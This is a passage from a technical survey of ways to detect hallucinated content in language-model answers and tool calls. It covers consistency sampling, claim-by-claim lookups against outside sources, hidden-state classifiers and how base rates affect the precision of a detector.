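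Disagreement between runs separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.34 to 0.55 when the same wrong answer repeated. Part of that gap is circular, because the researchers used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. With two other measures of variation, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

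*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition, which required a model's main answer and 15 further samples to all give the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. Larger models made fewer varying errors but the same number of constant ones, or slightly more. If that trend continues, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of errors.

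More samples won't solve this. *TrAC* (2026) points out that a unanimous vote gives the same confidence to a correct answer and a repeated error. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues more generally that a detector without outside knowledge can measure only a model's confidence or consistency.

Asking a different model helps because models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. But some false items are common to many models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models from four companies the same programming requests. Together, the models invented 2,282 different package names, and all five invented 104 of them. One likely cause is that they learned from the same tutorials, which use a package's informal name instead of the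 one needed to install it.

A model can also invent the same package name repeatedly. IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) describes an earlier study that reran 500 prompts that had produced invented packages, ten times each. The models repeated 43 percent of the invented names in every run. Agreement across all runs would therefore have been a poor test of whether a package existed, although Naser's results show that it works much better for academic papers.

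### Looking up each claim

Checking a claim against an outside source avoids the problem of repeated mistakes. For the list of grants, the procedure is:

1. Split each entry into claims about the recipient, the amount and the year.
2. Turn each claim into a question that doesn't contain the answer, such as "How much did the foundation give this charity in 2025?"
3. Find the answer in a source that doesn't depend on the agent, such as an annual report.
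4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or not found.

Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 method tested partly on list questions, automated much of this. The model drafted an answer, wrote questions to check it, answered them separately and revised the draft. But it answered the checking questions from memory, so a mistake it had learned firmly could survive. Newer systems search databases or the web instead.

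The results for HAD, a hallucination detector, show why outside evidence matters. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on about 90,000 examples to find, classify and correct errors by reading the task and the answer. In one example, the model identifies "TF-IDF", an older method of weighting words, as the false entry in a list of three supposed pre-trained language models. The main 14-billion-parameter version was 89.1 percent accurate at detecting whether answers in the researchers' own test contained any hallucination. However, its F1 score on wrongly recalled facts was only 35.9 percent because it often labelled those answers as free of hallucination, which the researchers attribute mainly to missing background knowledge.

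Even a successful lookup shows only that a grant is real, not that the list is grounded or complete.

### What a failed lookup means

Failing to find an item is strong evidence against it only if the source should contain every real item and the search would have found it. The foundation's own database should contain all of its grants, but a web search may miss a small grant because it never appeared online.

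Naser's study shows how much the matching rule can matter. A program searched three databases of academic papers for each of 69,557 references and scored the best match from 0 to 100, based on the title, authors and year. 41.7 percent of the references scored below the required 80, but 58.3 percent of those scored between 65 and 79. A model with web search classified 71 of 75 references from that range as real, along with 8 of 75 that had scored below 65.

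If those proportions hold for all the references that fell short of the required score, about 60 percent of them referred to real papers. Lowering the required score to 65 would cut the failure rate from 41.7 to 17.4 percent. The study's main hallucination rates therefore include many real papers with imperfect references, and probably more than 28.6 percent of the references that appeared in only one list were real.

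Churilov's study of package names had a similar problem. Its first versions compared names with lists saved in 2025, and the latest version checks them against the live registries. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of mentions counted as invented fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of those removed, 189 were import names for real packages that are installed under a different name, and 51 were packages created after the lists were saved but before the model named them. Most of the others were strings that no registry would accept as a name. Hallucination rates fell by about a fifth overall.

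The new procedure is a good model for other lookups. It queries each registry in two ways, then repeats both queries at least 12 hours later. It counts a name as absent only if all four queries agree, and records a server error as "unknown" instead of "absent".

A lookup can also succeed for an invented item. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names, including one with malware, so a search today would find them. To catch such cases, Churilov compared each package's creation date with the date of the model's answer. Citation errors can also seem supported when published papers repeat them. *GhostCite* found one paper cited under the same wrong title in 16 published papers, probably because a website's citation button supplied that title.

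Asking a language model whether an item is valid is not a safe substitute for finding its record. *GhostCite* gave 13 models 100 references from published papers, half valid and half invalid, with web search switched on. On average, the models judged 38 percent correctly, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56 percent, but it rejected 44 of the 50 valid references as well as all the invalid ones. The models ran through an outside service, so their search tools may not have worked fully. Even so, a checker should return its verdict with the matching record for someone to inspect.

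The time required depends on how many results people must check. Naser's program took a median of 1.2 seconds per reference. For *GhostCite*, sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking 2,530 flagged references by hand.

A first filter that takes little compute can reduce the number of lookups. Naser trained a classifier on features of the references themselves, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal name. Its AUROC was 0.876, and it averaged 0.834 on models left out of its training, though only 0.672 on Kimi K2.5. Naser estimates that it could avoid 40 to 60 percent of database queries. But its training labels came from the strict matching rule, so it may partly detect real papers with sloppy references.

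### Reading the model's hidden states

A classifier that uses a model's hidden states can assess a tool call as the model writes it, without generating more answers. Healy and colleagues collected 2,411 tool calls per model from agents using tools such as loan and body-mass calculators. They labelled a call bad if its function or arguments differed from a reference call.

Their classifier reads the final layer's activations at three places: the first token of the function name, the arguments (averaged together) and the closing bracket. A small neural network turns these activations into a probability that the call is bad. If the probability is too high, the harness can block the call or ask the user to confirm it.

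The study compared this classifier with repeated sampling, which made each call three times and measured how well the results agreed. The table gives accuracy over all calls and recall on the bad ones. The last column gives the accuracy of accepting every call in the classifier's test set.

| Model | Accuracy, classifier | Accuracy, repeated sampling | Bad calls caught, classifier | Bad calls caught, repeated sampling | Accuracy if every call is accepted |
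|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86% | 95% | 53% | 79% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 93.5% | 61% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen-7B | 74% | 94% | 62% | 45% | 83% |

On bad calls alone, the classifier's recall was 0.62 on Qwen-7B, and it caught fewer bad calls than repeated sampling on the other two models. The paper's own comparison is more favourable to the classifier, with a recall of 0.74 on Qwen-7B against 0.45 for repeated sampling. However, the 0.74 averages recall over good and bad calls, while the 0.45 appears to cover only bad calls.

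Even on Qwen-7B, only 34 percent of the calls it flagged were bad, and accepting every call would have been more accurate. The two methods also seem to have been tested on different data. The accuracy and recall of repeated sampling imply that about 24 percent of Llama's calls were bad, while the classifier's results show 43 percent. The classifier's clear advantage is speed, since it needs no extra samples.

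The classifier from Healy and colleagues is also unsuited to detecting a skipped search, because it reads the function name, arguments and closing bracket of a tool call. If an agent lists ten grants without making a call, the reply contains none of these. Healy and colleagues include tool bypass in their definition of a hallucination, but they trained one classifier for all types of error and didn't report a separate score for bypass.

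In a further test on Qwen-7B, simpler inputs such as an average over the whole sequence worked about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.716 and 0.721. A classifier could compute such an average for a reply without a call, but it would need training examples that separate necessary searches from unnecessary ones. Otherwise it might learn only to detect that the call is missing, which is already known from the harness. Cheng and colleagues' probes for tool necessity are closer to what this task needs, because they work from the question before the model has made or skipped a call.

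Other classifiers use the hidden states of the answer itself. Tan and colleagues trained such classifiers to detect wrong answers to short factual questions. On a model's constant errors, they achieved an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. That is much better than semantic entropy, but below the 0.86 to 0.96 that the same kind of classifier achieved on errors that varied.

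Adding the hidden states of a second model that had read the answer raised the range on constant errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B alone gave an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for Qwen2.5-7B's own. This could help users of closed commercial models, because they can give the answer to an open-weight model and use that model's hidden states. However, the method still tests whether an answer is true, not whether it is grounded.

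### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with good error rates can still raise mostly false alarms if ungrounded answers are rare. Suppose 5 percent of 1,000 answers are ungrounded, and a detector catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the grounded ones. It correctly flags 40 of the 50 ungrounded answers and wrongly flags about 48 of the 950 grounded ones, so fewer than half of its alarms are correct.

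In general, if *b* is the share of answers that are ungrounded (the base rate), *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

| Ungrounded answers per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
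| 50 | 40 | about 48 | 46% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |

Researchers often test detectors on data with a large share of bad answers, so the precision they report can be far higher than what users will see. *GhostCite* used the same reference checker in two settings. When models generated the references, the checker flagged about half of them, and a manual check of 400 flagged references found that 392 were invalid.

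Then the checker examined about 2.2 million references in published papers. It flagged 2,530, of which only 739, or 29 percent, were invalid. Another 1,301 were valid papers that the checker had failed to match, and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The checker wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand references, but false alarms still outnumbered correct flags because only about one reference in 3,000 was known to be invalid.

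False alarms are more likely with lists because any entry can be wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of grounded entries and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one entry in about 30 percent of fully grounded lists of seven grants (1 − 0.95⁷). Discarding every list with a flagged entry would therefore reject many fully grounded lists.

An alarm is better used to decide which answers to check. In the example with 1,000 answers, looking up only the 88 flagged ones would take less than a tenth of the work of looking up all of them. The lookups would clear most of the false alarms, but they would also clear any ungrounded answer that happened to be true.
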